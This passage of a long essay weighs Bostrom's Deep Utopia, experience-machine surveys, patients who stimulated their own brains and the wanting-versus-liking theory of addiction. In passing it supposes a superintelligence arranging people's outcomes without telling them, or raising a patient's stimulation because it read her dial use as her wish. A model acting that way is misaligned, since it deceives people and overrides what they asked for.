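Alexander finds part of this layer "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, to give the climber a reason to go. The birthday dinner seems less contrived, since Ben's friend would have wanted it anyway. But she lives in a world where people can edit their wishes, and she could make herself just as happy with the machine's cooking. So Ben has a purpose only as long as she prefers to keep wanting his cooking. Alexander's example of a dead grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her is stronger, because nobody can now edit her wish. A hedonist who doesn't believe in an afterlife will reply that remembering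 her does her no good.

Parenting may survive in this layer. Bostrom told Bi that a better robot, even one nobody could tell apart from the parent, would not continue the parent and child's existing relationship. This is consistent with what he says about the AI nanny, because a parent's care could be worse than the machine's and still preserve a relationship that parent and child both value.

Bostrom uses the idea of "quiet values" to answer the worry that birthday dinners and rituals are too slight to fill a life. He thinks urgent needs hide subtler reasons, as the sun hides the stars during the day. If nobody were suffering, people could rightly give more attention to honouring their ancestors or to the beauty of how they spend a day. This is a plausible account of attention, but it is harder to say whether these reasons would matter enough to fill a life, since they don't become more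 important just because the urgent ones are gone.

### Sport and religion after complete knowledge

Alexander doubts that even games would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands the biology and training that determine success. If a computer could use a lifter's genes and training plan to predict exactly what she would lift in two years' time, the winner would be whichever gifted athlete missed the fewest sessions. Team sports would be harder to predict, perhaps because of gusts of wind, so the computer might only be able to give one side a 78.6 per cent chance of winning. If athletes could buy robot bodies, the richest would win, and the remaining skill would mostly be in arguing about what counts as an unfair advantage.

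Bostrom's account of games suggests a reply, because rules can exclude knowledge as easily as they exclude a helicopter. Players could agree not to run the forecast, and organisers could assign similar bodies at random. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom suggests that ignorance might become scarce enough to save for special occasions, like the last bottles of a vintage champagne. People still enjoy playing chess although computers have long played it better, which gives the reply some support. But a program that beats both players doesn't predict which of them will win, so chess players haven't yet faced the kind of forecast that worries Alexander.

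Religion is harder to protect with a rule. Alexander imagines minds intelligent enough to work out which religion is true. If none is, there is nothing to worship, and if one is, going to church might become as routine as paying taxes. He also asks how people could repent if they could have their sinfulness edited out. Some believers could answer that certainty would improve worship, because they hope to see God directly in heaven and don't see doubt as part of the point. People who go to services to honour their ancestors could also carry on. But there is no good reply for someone who cares whether her faith is true and learns that it is false. She could have the discovery erased from her memory, but she would have to choose this knowing that the belief she was about to regain was false.

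Alexander is more enthusiastic about zones where utopia doesn't apply, which Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who thinks Everest is worthless without danger could go where no machine will rescue her. Alexander asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice, and whether the law should let people enter without a safe word. He then extends the idea to farming villages where people go hungry if the crop fails, and to a century spent as Napoleon with no memory of any other life. The farmers would face real hunger, but the imitation Napoleon would be living in an experience machine, so people who object to living in one will not accept him as an example of restored purpose.

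Alexander also wishes Bostrom had written a story set in his utopia, and isn't sure he could write a convincing one himself. The complaint about the book is fair, but the difficulty of writing such a story is weak evidence against the utopia, because stories depend on trouble and many contented lives would make poor novels.

### Whether the loss of purpose matters

Hammerton's criticism is more fundamental, because it would apply even if every game survived. He discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines do everything better, people produce nothing of value that wouldn't exist without them. Bostrom accepts that such lives would lack one ingredient of meaning on Metz's theory, but asks why loving and appreciating the good isn't enough. It can be enough on Bostrom's own theory, in which a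 life has meaning through a purpose that takes up much of it and reaches beyond everyday concerns.

Hammerton finds two gaps in this answer. Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, but he doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals. He also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning. As with pleasure and accomplishment, they could make up for it if the values of these goods are added together, but not if they are multiplied.

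Bostrom could answer part of the objection with his own fifth layer. As long as Ben's friend wants dinner from him in particular, Ben's effort isn't redundant, because he produces something of value that no machine could. Metz might not think a dinner is enough. But most people today don't transform society or save many lives either, as Alexander points out, and few would conclude that their lives are meaningless. The people who still lose out are mainly those who want to do something great that the world needs, and Bostrom has little to offer them beyond other pleasures and goals.

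Other critics suspect that the problem is specific to one culture. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that Bostrom asks his question on behalf of people much like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. The book has little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which many people in the past wanted badly. Hanson compares this focus to the Soviet belief that advanced aliens would be communists. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which McCluskey thinks may be the best answer to the loss of purpose.

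If people can live well without purpose, as McCluskey suggests, a post-instrumental world threatens them less than Bostrom fears, but they also have less reason to refuse a life of quiet bliss. Hanson's examples raise a different problem, which no amount of wealth will solve. A conqueror needs somebody to conquer, so a world that satisfied him would have to harm someone else or give him a game instead of real conquest.

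Bostrom prescribes little, which partly protects him from criticism. The fifth layer doesn't specify which traditions people should keep, and he tells Clearer Thinking that it's hard to form a view of such a world that reflects more than one's upbringing and personality. But he still writes as though its inhabitants would resemble present-day people. Arena Magazine objects that humans who could change themselves would want to, and that a plastic utopia would mostly contain other kinds of beings. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that people who survive and remain human won't be very different. Both could be right if some people choose to change and others don't.

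### Whether free people would drift into bliss

People in a world that offers all five layers might still end up with only the first. Bostrom admits it is "not completely obvious how people will choose". He expects AI companions to become very good company, and wonders whether a younger generation would see the preference for human friends as a hang-up. If people stopped needing one another, the fifth layer would be lost.

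If engineers can attach delight to any activity, as Pearce hopes, people would have less reason to give up the other layers of a good life for pleasure. A climber could enjoy herself as much as someone lying in bed. But climbing would still take effort, and she could have her wish to climb removed in an afternoon, so she might still stop.

How many people end up in uniform bliss depends much on whether those who choose it can later leave. Suppose that each century 1 per cent of the people still living varied lives choose bliss, that nobody dies or is born, and that bliss removes any wish to leave it. After 10,000 years, about 37 per cent of the population would still be living varied lives. After 50,000 years, less than 1 per cent would be, even though 99 per cent of the people who could still choose had refused bliss in every century. If 1 per cent of the people in bliss also left it each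 century, the two groups would settle at equal sizes.

The purposes that people give one another could also collapse together. Suppose a village festival has 100 participants. One will drop out whatever the others do, another once one person has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. Everyone leaves. But if the second person would stay until two others had gone, only the first would leave, and the festival would continue with 99. Two villages whose residents have almost identical wishes could therefore have very different futures. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same reasoning in 1978 to explain why one crowd may riot when a similar crowd does not.

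The two calculations show that a solved world could lose most of its variety even if no machine is badly designed and no one forces the change. They are not forecasts, and the craving that some pleasures produce could speed up the drift.

Bostrom argues that the end of practical need would not by itself make human life empty. The layers support that conclusion well for anyone who can enjoy a walk or a game without needing it to be useful, but he doesn't argue that people would keep choosing such activities. In the discussion below McCluskey's review, a reader asks how Bostrom thinks people should use the power to engineer away sadness. The reply is that the book contains only a general presumption that they will use it wisely.

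Bostrom also assumes a world whose problems have all been solved. Chace finds that implausible because solving problems has always revealed new ones, so people might never run out of useful things to do. McCluskey adds that a growing population could eventually use up the wealth that everything else depends on. Most importantly, *Deep Utopia* assumes a machine that does what people want, so the book can't be evidence that a real superintelligence would.

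Good government would need a way to check on people who had chosen bliss. A safe word would help the climber in the crevasse, who wants to get out, but not someone whose bliss had removed the wish to leave. Others would therefore have to decide in advance whether to wake that person from time to time and ask if they wanted to leave.

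## Whether people value anything besides pleasure

In Bostrom's utopia anyone could have permanent pleasure, and he isn't sure how many people would choose it. Their choice would depend partly on whether they want anything besides pleasure. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank.

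Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, tries to remove every practical reason for refusing to plug into the machine. Users pick their next two years of experiences from a large library, then spend a short time outside the tank picking the two years after that. Inside, they think it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. In a second version, from 1989, people plug in for life, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and a random device can supply surprises. Nozick is asking whether a life inside the machine could be the best life there is, not just whether it is better than a life of torture.

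Robert Nozick expects people to refuse to plug into a machine that would give them any experience they wanted, for three reasons. They want to do things, such as write a novel, and not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither kind nor unkind. And they want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up.

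Nozick then imagines other machines to fill these gaps. A "transformation machine" would turn people into whoever they wanted to be, and a "result machine" would bring about in the real world any result they would have produced. A faithful superintelligence could offer something close to the result machine, such as curing the disease that a doctor had hoped to cure. Nozick finds it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

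### From a refusal to a theory of well-being

Getting from a refusal to the conclusion that hedonism is false takes several steps. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the central ones in much the same way:

1. The machine would give a person more pleasure than ordinary life does.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even if they ignored their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
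4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. Hedonism rules this out, so hedonism is false.

Surveys can test the second step and help with the third, because both are about preferences, but they can't test the fourth, which is about well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares the fourth step with an argument about money: most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about it is making a mistake. Nozick didn't want to rest his case on preferences either. In 1989 he wrote that people desire a connection to reality because it is important, and that it is important whether or not they desire it.

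He also describes a case with no tank or electrodes. A man takes pride in his art and in what he believes are a faithful partner and loving children. He never finds out that critics snicker at his work, his partner has affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however good it felt.

Yudkowsky tells a simpler story in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them. He sees no value in a discovery that nobody enjoys, just as he sees none in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room. But he thinks the full value requires both a real discovery and someone who enjoys it, and the pill supplies only the joy. He also cares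 whether people reach a good state through their own efforts or because somebody powerful arranged it without telling them, as a superintelligence easily could.

Yudkowsky refuses the pill even though he accepts that it might be more fun, so his reason isn't that he expects less pleasure. If he is right about himself, at least one person has preferences about things other than his own experiences. His refusal doesn't show that the pill would be bad for him or how many other people would refuse it.

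### The experiments

For decades philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would refuse to plug into the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists 28 authors who treated the argument as a decisive refutation of hedonism or similar theories. Experimenters have since presented several versions of the choice to students and online survey respondents.

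The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. In his story, partly quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), an official tells the reader that they have been living in a machine because of a mix-up. The reader can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to real life. De Brigard gave each of three versions to 24 students. In one, real life was a maximum-security prison, in another it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and the third did not describe it.

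In 2012, Weijers surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students, giving each group a different scenario. In one scenario, about 80 students decided what was best for a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in 2018. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, about a Boris who would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) describes more recent experiments in which Americans on the same website imagined being offered a permanent move into a machine in the year 2062. In one version, their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

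| The choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
| --- | --- |
| Stay in the machine, or leave it for prison | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or leave it for an undescribed life | 46% |
| Stay in the machine, or leave it for riches in Monaco | 50% |
| Enter Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Choose the machine for Boris, who was happier there | 55% |
| Enter a machine, in Hindriks and Douven's short version | 29% |
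| Take a pill instead | 53% |
| Choose the machine for Boris, who would be equally happy outside | 10% |
| Enter a machine in 2062 | 42% |
| Enter a machine in 2062, after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |

The share of people who choose reality over the machine ranges from 13 per cent to 90 per cent, depending on what the machine offers, what people would be leaving and who is choosing.

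### Attachment to the familiar

Part of the variation may come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Someone with this bias would stay wherever she thinks she already lives, whether in reality or in the machine, so her refusing Nozick's offer would not be evidence that she values reality.

De Brigard's best evidence on this comes from the version that didn't describe the students' life outside the machine. Nearly all of them should have left the machine if only reality mattered to them, or stayed if only familiarity did, and 54 per cent left. Both motives were probably at work, but with 24 students in a group, chance could move the result by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Philosophers often cite a lower figure of 13 per cent, but that comes from the version in which the life outside was in prison, which people have plenty of reason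 to avoid even if they have no attachment to the familiar.

As Rowland points out, De Brigard's reversal doesn't remove the bias, because the machine has become the familiar option. Weijers's scenario about Boris is a better test because both kinds of life are equally familiar to Boris, and the person answering isn't giving up anything. Weijers also told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and assume the machine always worked.

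Acceptance rose by about 40 points between Nozick's version and this one, and Weijers used two intermediate versions to measure how much each change contributed. In the first, people still chose for themselves, but wording that left less room for irrelevant worries raised acceptance by 16 points. Choosing for a stranger added 12 points, and giving the stranger a life split between the machine and reality added another 12. In an earlier run in 2011, the split life also raised acceptance by 12 points, from 48 to 60 per cent.

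Only the split life deals directly with familiarity, but it also made reality look worse, because students learned that nearly all of Boris's best experiences had happened in the machine and nearly all of his worst in reality. Choosing for a stranger might change people's answers partly by weakening the pull of the familiar, but people may also care less about a stranger's achievements than about their own. Attachment to the familiar plausibly explains between a few and 24 of the 40 points. After all the adjustments, about 45 per cent still chose reality for Boris. Weijers concludes that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

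*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still cites status quo bias and adds aversion to risk. Risk is a plausible reason to refuse a real offer, since a person who plugs in for life has no recourse if the machine breaks down. It is a poor reason to refuse Nozick's machine, which works perfectly by definition, but many people seem unable to believe that. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of the students who refused in Weijers's test of Nozick's version gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear of malfunction. Another 10 per cent added frightening details. If we exclude all of these refusals and keep everyone who accepted, roughly three-quarters of the remaining students refused. People can't always say why they made a choice, though, so their stated reasons are only a rough guide.

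Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the experience machine thought experiment and found that their answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople gave reasons that departed from the story. For example, one philosopher who refused the machine explained, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

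Researchers count that answer as a failure to follow instructions, because the story tells people to set their responsibilities aside. Setting them aside makes sense if the aim is to find out what is good for the person who plugs in. But a machine that serves preferences needs to know what people want, and wanting to be with one's husband and son is a good example of a preference for something besides one's own pleasure. The instructions therefore exclude some of the best evidence that people have such preferences.

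### Families and pills

The two versions set in 2062 show how much other people matter. Weijers asked 140 people about the first and 101 about the second. In both, the machine was vastly more enjoyable than real life, free of illness and full of improved versions of the user's favourite people. In the version where the user's real family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 32 per cent refused, compared with 58 per cent in the other.

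Someone who cared only about pleasure should have accepted both times. The people who would refuse the first offer but accept the second must have cared about something else, most likely the company of the real people they love, or a duty not to abandon them. Attachment to the familiar can't be the whole explanation, since their ordinary surroundings were just as familiar in the second version. But it may be hard to separate attachment to one's life from attachment to the people in it. The philosopher Basil Smith had made a similar complaint about De Brigard's experiment, in which leaving the machine might also mean losing every relationship the students thought they had.

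Hindriks and Douven found that 53 per cent would take the pill, compared with 29 per cent who would enter the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. A woman who takes it can still have dinner with her sister and know that her sister is there. But she gives up having feelings that suit the occasion, so she might be delighted at a funeral.

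Her choice is therefore closer to Pearce's proposal for raising everyone's mood than to Nozick's tank, and someone who cares a great deal about reality could still accept the pill. It also differs from the choice Yudkowsky describes, because his pill replaces scientific work. The experiment suggests that people are readier to accept artificial pleasure when they can keep the rest of their lives, but it doesn't show how many would take a pill that made everything else in their lives unnecessary.

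### How much pleasure people would give up

Someone who chooses the machine may still value things besides pleasure. Rowland argues that many people may value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. Suppose Anna values contact with reality at 30 units, and the machine offers 100 units of pleasure. If she would live in a prison outside, with 5 units of pleasure, that life is worth 35 to her and she stays in the machine. If she would live in a villa in Monaco, with 90 units of pleasure, that life is worth 120 and she leaves. Her values are the same in both cases. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, likewise argues that people's answers reflect trade-offs between goods and don't reveal which things they consider good.

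To test whether people value reality at all, Rowland made the two lives equally pleasant. Of the 81 people asked, 73 chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a severe flaw that people could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would want to. I agree that this is a flaw, but I would expect people who saw no difference to split about evenly between the boxes, and the respondents split nine to one. Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

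Even so, a choice between equally pleasant lives can't show how much reality matters. Weijers and Nicholls call this the "freebie problem". Suppose Anna is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true, but sees a 1 per cent chance that contact with reality is worth as much as 10 units of pleasure. If both lives contain 100 units of pleasure, the one in contact with reality has an expected value of 100.1 and the other has 100. Anna chooses reality because she gives up no pleasure by doing so, but she would choose the other life if it contained a fifth of a unit more pleasure.

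How people weigh pleasure against reality affects how bad it would be for a superintelligence to leave reality out of its goal. For those who chose the machine for the happier Boris, enough pleasure can apparently make up for the loss of reality, as if the two values were added together. Those who chose reality may have thought that no amount of pleasure would be enough, or only that this amount wasn't. The experiments didn't measure how much pleasure, if any, would have changed their choice.

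Surveys about more ordinary choices also suggest that people value things besides pleasure. In 2012 the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues presented people with pairs of options, such as a job with higher pay and one that left more time for sleep. They asked each person which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers usually matched. Where they differed, people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain the choice.

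Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos offered similar choices to nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States in 2017. People might choose between a life high in happiness but low in income, health or career success, and a life with the reverse. Most chose the happier life, but many chose health over happiness. Some may have doubted that anyone could be ill and happy, as Weijers's students doubted that the machine would work.

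A year later, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked more than 8,000 people in many countries how much happiness, pleasure, freedom and health they would choose if they could have any amount. Many chose less than the maximum. People in cultures that emphasise contradiction and change chose less than people elsewhere, so an ideal level of happiness based on one country's answers would not suit everyone.

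People may also care about the order in which happiness comes. Nozick suggests that most people would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the total happiness were the same, and would give up a little of the total for the happier ending. This preference is only about happiness, but a machine that maximised total happiness would ignore it.

This evidence shows only what people say they prefer. Many say they want things besides their own pleasure and would give up some pleasure to have them, but many would also give those things up for a great deal of pleasure. They were imagining a machine that nobody has built, and their answers could change as virtual worlds improve. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people more interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine, though he tested many possible influences without correcting for the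 number of tests. A superintelligence that wanted to respect people's preferences would have to ask them at the time, and would probably get different answers from different people.

### Why a hedonist can accept the results

People can want things that do them no good. If Anna refuses the machine because she loves her family, a hedonist can agree that she prefers a life with them and still hold that she would be better off in the machine. The hedonist could say the same even if every person in every experiment had chosen reality.

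A hedonist can also explain where such preferences come from. In ordinary life, people who look for real friends and real achievements usually end up happier than people who settle for pretence, so they learn to want the real thing. The philosopher Silverstein makes a bolder claim, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that pleasure shapes every desire, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The claim is hard to test because its defenders can attribute any refusal to an unconscious desire for pleasure. De Lazari-Radek and Singer offer another explanation for cases in which two lives feel exactly the same. The real life does some good for others, so people may rate it higher for moral reasons, not because it is better for the person living it. Rowland asked what was best for Boris himself, but people may find it hard to separate that question from the moral one.

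Hedonists who defend their view with these replies are treating preferences as poor evidence of what is good for people. They therefore can't also cite the 68 per cent who accepted the machine as support for hedonism.

Desire theorists can't set preferences aside in this way. On their view, people who want to enter the machine, and still want to after careful thought, are better off inside it. Many people who would refuse to enter will find that hard to believe.

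## Whether strong pleasure or craving overrides what people want

Nobody has built an experience machine, but surgeons have put electrodes into people's brains, and a few patients could turn up the current themselves. Their behavior is evidence that surveys can't provide, although there have been very few such patients and nearly all were seriously ill. Much of the other evidence comes from experiments on rats, which are also the source of the term "wireheading".

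### The rats behind the word

The psychologist James Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat, which was free to wander about an open field, kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954) then reported, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, that such stimulation acts as a reward. "Reinforcement" means only that an animal repeats whatever brought the stimulation. Two years later, Olds described the work in *Scientific American* under the title "Pleasure centers in the brain", which is a claim about how the rat feels.

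The effect of stimulation depends greatly on where the electrode is placed. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly through 36 of them and avoided stimulation through 11.

The caption to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, based on Olds's 1956 article, reports that some rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. Writers on AI often describe a more dramatic effect. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, says that self-stimulation "completely displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water" and led to an early death. The behavior described in the caption doesn't show this, since a rat can go without sleep for a day and still be interested in food.

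The starvation in the story comes from a real experiment, reported by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Rats could eat for only a limited time each day, and during that time they could press one bar for food or another for brain stimulation. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the stimulation even though they were starving. So a hungry animal that has to choose between food and stimulation may choose stimulation, at least at some sites in the brain. The experiment doesn't show that a rat with food always in its cage would starve, since that rat could press for an hour and eat afterwards.

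### Patients who controlled the current

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950. Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, described two patients who could stimulate themselves. In HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator for 17 weeks while a counter recorded which buttons he pressed. His favourite button sent current to the septal region, deep in the front of the brain. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious.

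Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19. In one three-hour session B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times, and on other occasions 1,500 and 900 times, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. He protested whenever Heath's staff took the device away. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards others and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

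As the title of that paper indicates, Heath was trying to change B-19's sexual orientation. He hired a prostitute and stimulated B-19's brain while the two had sex. B-19 had a history of depression and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is hard to regard his consent as free. Heath claimed lasting success, but a later review of his work casts doubt on it, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of lacking controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". An article in The New York Review of Books cites the psychologist Alan Baumeister's finding that, in Heath's wider programme, two subjects in one study died of brain abscesses after the surgery, while others had seizures and infections. The press counts are probably the most reliable part of B-19's case, because the reports of his feelings come from researchers who had a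 strong interest in what he felt.

The clearest human case of compulsion came later, by accident. Doctors had put an electrode into a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and it also gave her erotic sensations. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the case report. She kept the stimulator at 75 per cent of its maximum, with short bursts at full strength, though these never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, despite episodes of racing heartbeat, and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged someone to limit her access, then soon demanded the stimulator back. Over two years she became anxious, felt detached from herself and did almost nothing.

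In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, Portenoy (1986) concludes that one patient's case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. A single case can show that such addiction is possible, but not how common it is. A machine that inferred this patient's preferences from how she used the stimulator's dial would have given her more current, but she had also asked people to keep the dial away from her.

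A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety behaved quite differently. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had helped him. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts after the man came in for a new battery in Tübingen, asking him to rate his feelings out of ten. At 1 volt he put his well-being at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 4 volts his well-being was 10, his anxiety had gone and he was smiling broadly. "It's like being high on drugs," he said. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

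They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man gave in. He later stopped coming for check-ups.

Discussing the case in 2012, Synofzik and two colleagues saw nothing necessarily unethical in raising a person's happiness this way, but they pointed to the cost and the lack of evidence that it would do the patient good. They argued that doctors needn't exceed a therapeutic setting just because a patient asks, and added that patients don't set their own pacemakers. The comparison is weak, since a patient knows much more about his mood than about his heart rhythm.

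The man's pleasure seems to have been real, and it didn't overwhelm his judgement. He could tell that 5 volts was too much, and he asked for a little more happiness, not the maximum. But he experienced the stronger settings only during a short test, so nobody knows what he would have asked for after a month at 4 volts.

Other patients have felt something similar. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people, seven of whom had been in unusually high spirits for about two days after a change in their stimulator settings. Most of them enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, while two found it a bit too much. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, a man receiving current in his amygdala laughed and said he "could do this all day". The high can also impair behaviour.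 *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a calm man who became ecstatic when his doctors activated a different electrode contact. He paced the room, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. He calmed down when they restored the old setting.

### Why pressing a button need not mean enjoying it

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, at the University of Michigan, distinguish liking, which is the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", a pull towards a reward and towards anything that signals it. They keep the quotation marks because this pull can act without a conscious wish, and even against one. They came to think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, causes "wanting" rather than pleasure. The dominant theory in the 1980s was that dopamine caused the pleasure of a reward, and many neuroscientists continued to believe it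 for years.

Animals can't describe their feelings, so researchers measure liking by watching their faces. Rats, apes and human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe experiments in which a toxin destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as normal rats do when experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food and ate more of it but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

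People with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, also give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting one. But up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that stimulate their dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribe, although they don't like it any more than other patients do.

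Craving can occur without any pleasure. In one experiment, researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though nothing suggested that the shocks had become pleasant. In another study, cocaine users repeatedly chose a button that delivered a dose too weak to feel over one that delivered salt water, while insisting that both doses were worthless and that they were pressing the two buttons equally.

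In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge traces "wanting" and "liking" to different brain systems. The "wanting" system is large and robust and includes the long dopamine pathways. "Liking" depends on a network of "hedonic hotspots", small patches of tissue that can intensify the pleasure of a sweet taste. He suggests this is one reason intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists other hotspots in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and parts of the cortex. An electrode that misses these spots could still reach the "wanting" system, so a surgeon trying to produce pleasure may well produce craving instead.

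Berridge applied the distinction to B-19 in 2004. According to Gizmodo, he doubted that the man was enjoying himself as much as his button-pressing suggested. B-19 pressed 1,200 times in three hours, or about once every nine seconds. If each press had been deeply satisfying, he might have paused to enjoy it. But each press may have given him only a moment's pleasure, so he had to press again to feel more. The press count fits both craving with little pleasure and pleasure that fades quickly, but his own reports of pleasure favour the latter. The man with narcolepsy is a better example of craving with little pleasure, because he himself described the impatience and the missing climax.

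Robinson and Berridge use the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system of vulnerable people more sensitive to the drug and its cues, and the change can last for years. They cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol problems came to want alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Some researchers instead think addicts mainly take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal, others stress habit or weakened self-control, and a few deny that addiction is ever compulsive. None of these explanations requires the drug to keep giving pleasure, so on almost any current theory, a person's determination to get something is poor evidence that they enjoy it.

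Robinson and Berridge think that craving distorts how people choose, so that they choose the drug, but does not remove their ability to choose. They compare it to starvation, in which food fills a person's thoughts and becomes nearly irresistible. An addict may resist many times, but one failure can bring a relapse. Someone with a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge has about a 5 per cent chance of resisting 300 in a row.

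### When there is something else to choose

Most experiments on addiction let an animal only take the drug or do nothing, as the review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* points out. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) also offered rats a different reward. One lever delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried both levers and then made eight choices, and 94 per cent of the rats came to prefer the sweet water.

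Lenoir and colleagues checked several other explanations. Rats still preferred sweet water when the researchers raised the cocaine dose to half of what would cause convulsions, and when the rats had to wait up to 18 seconds for the water. So did 11 rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks and had more than tripled their intake. After ten days of choosing, none of the 11 preferred cocaine. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes a follow-up in which rats had to do up to 16 times as much work for sweet water as for cocaine, so that researchers could find the point at which they were indifferent between the two. It also reports that most rats valued sweet water more than cocaine.

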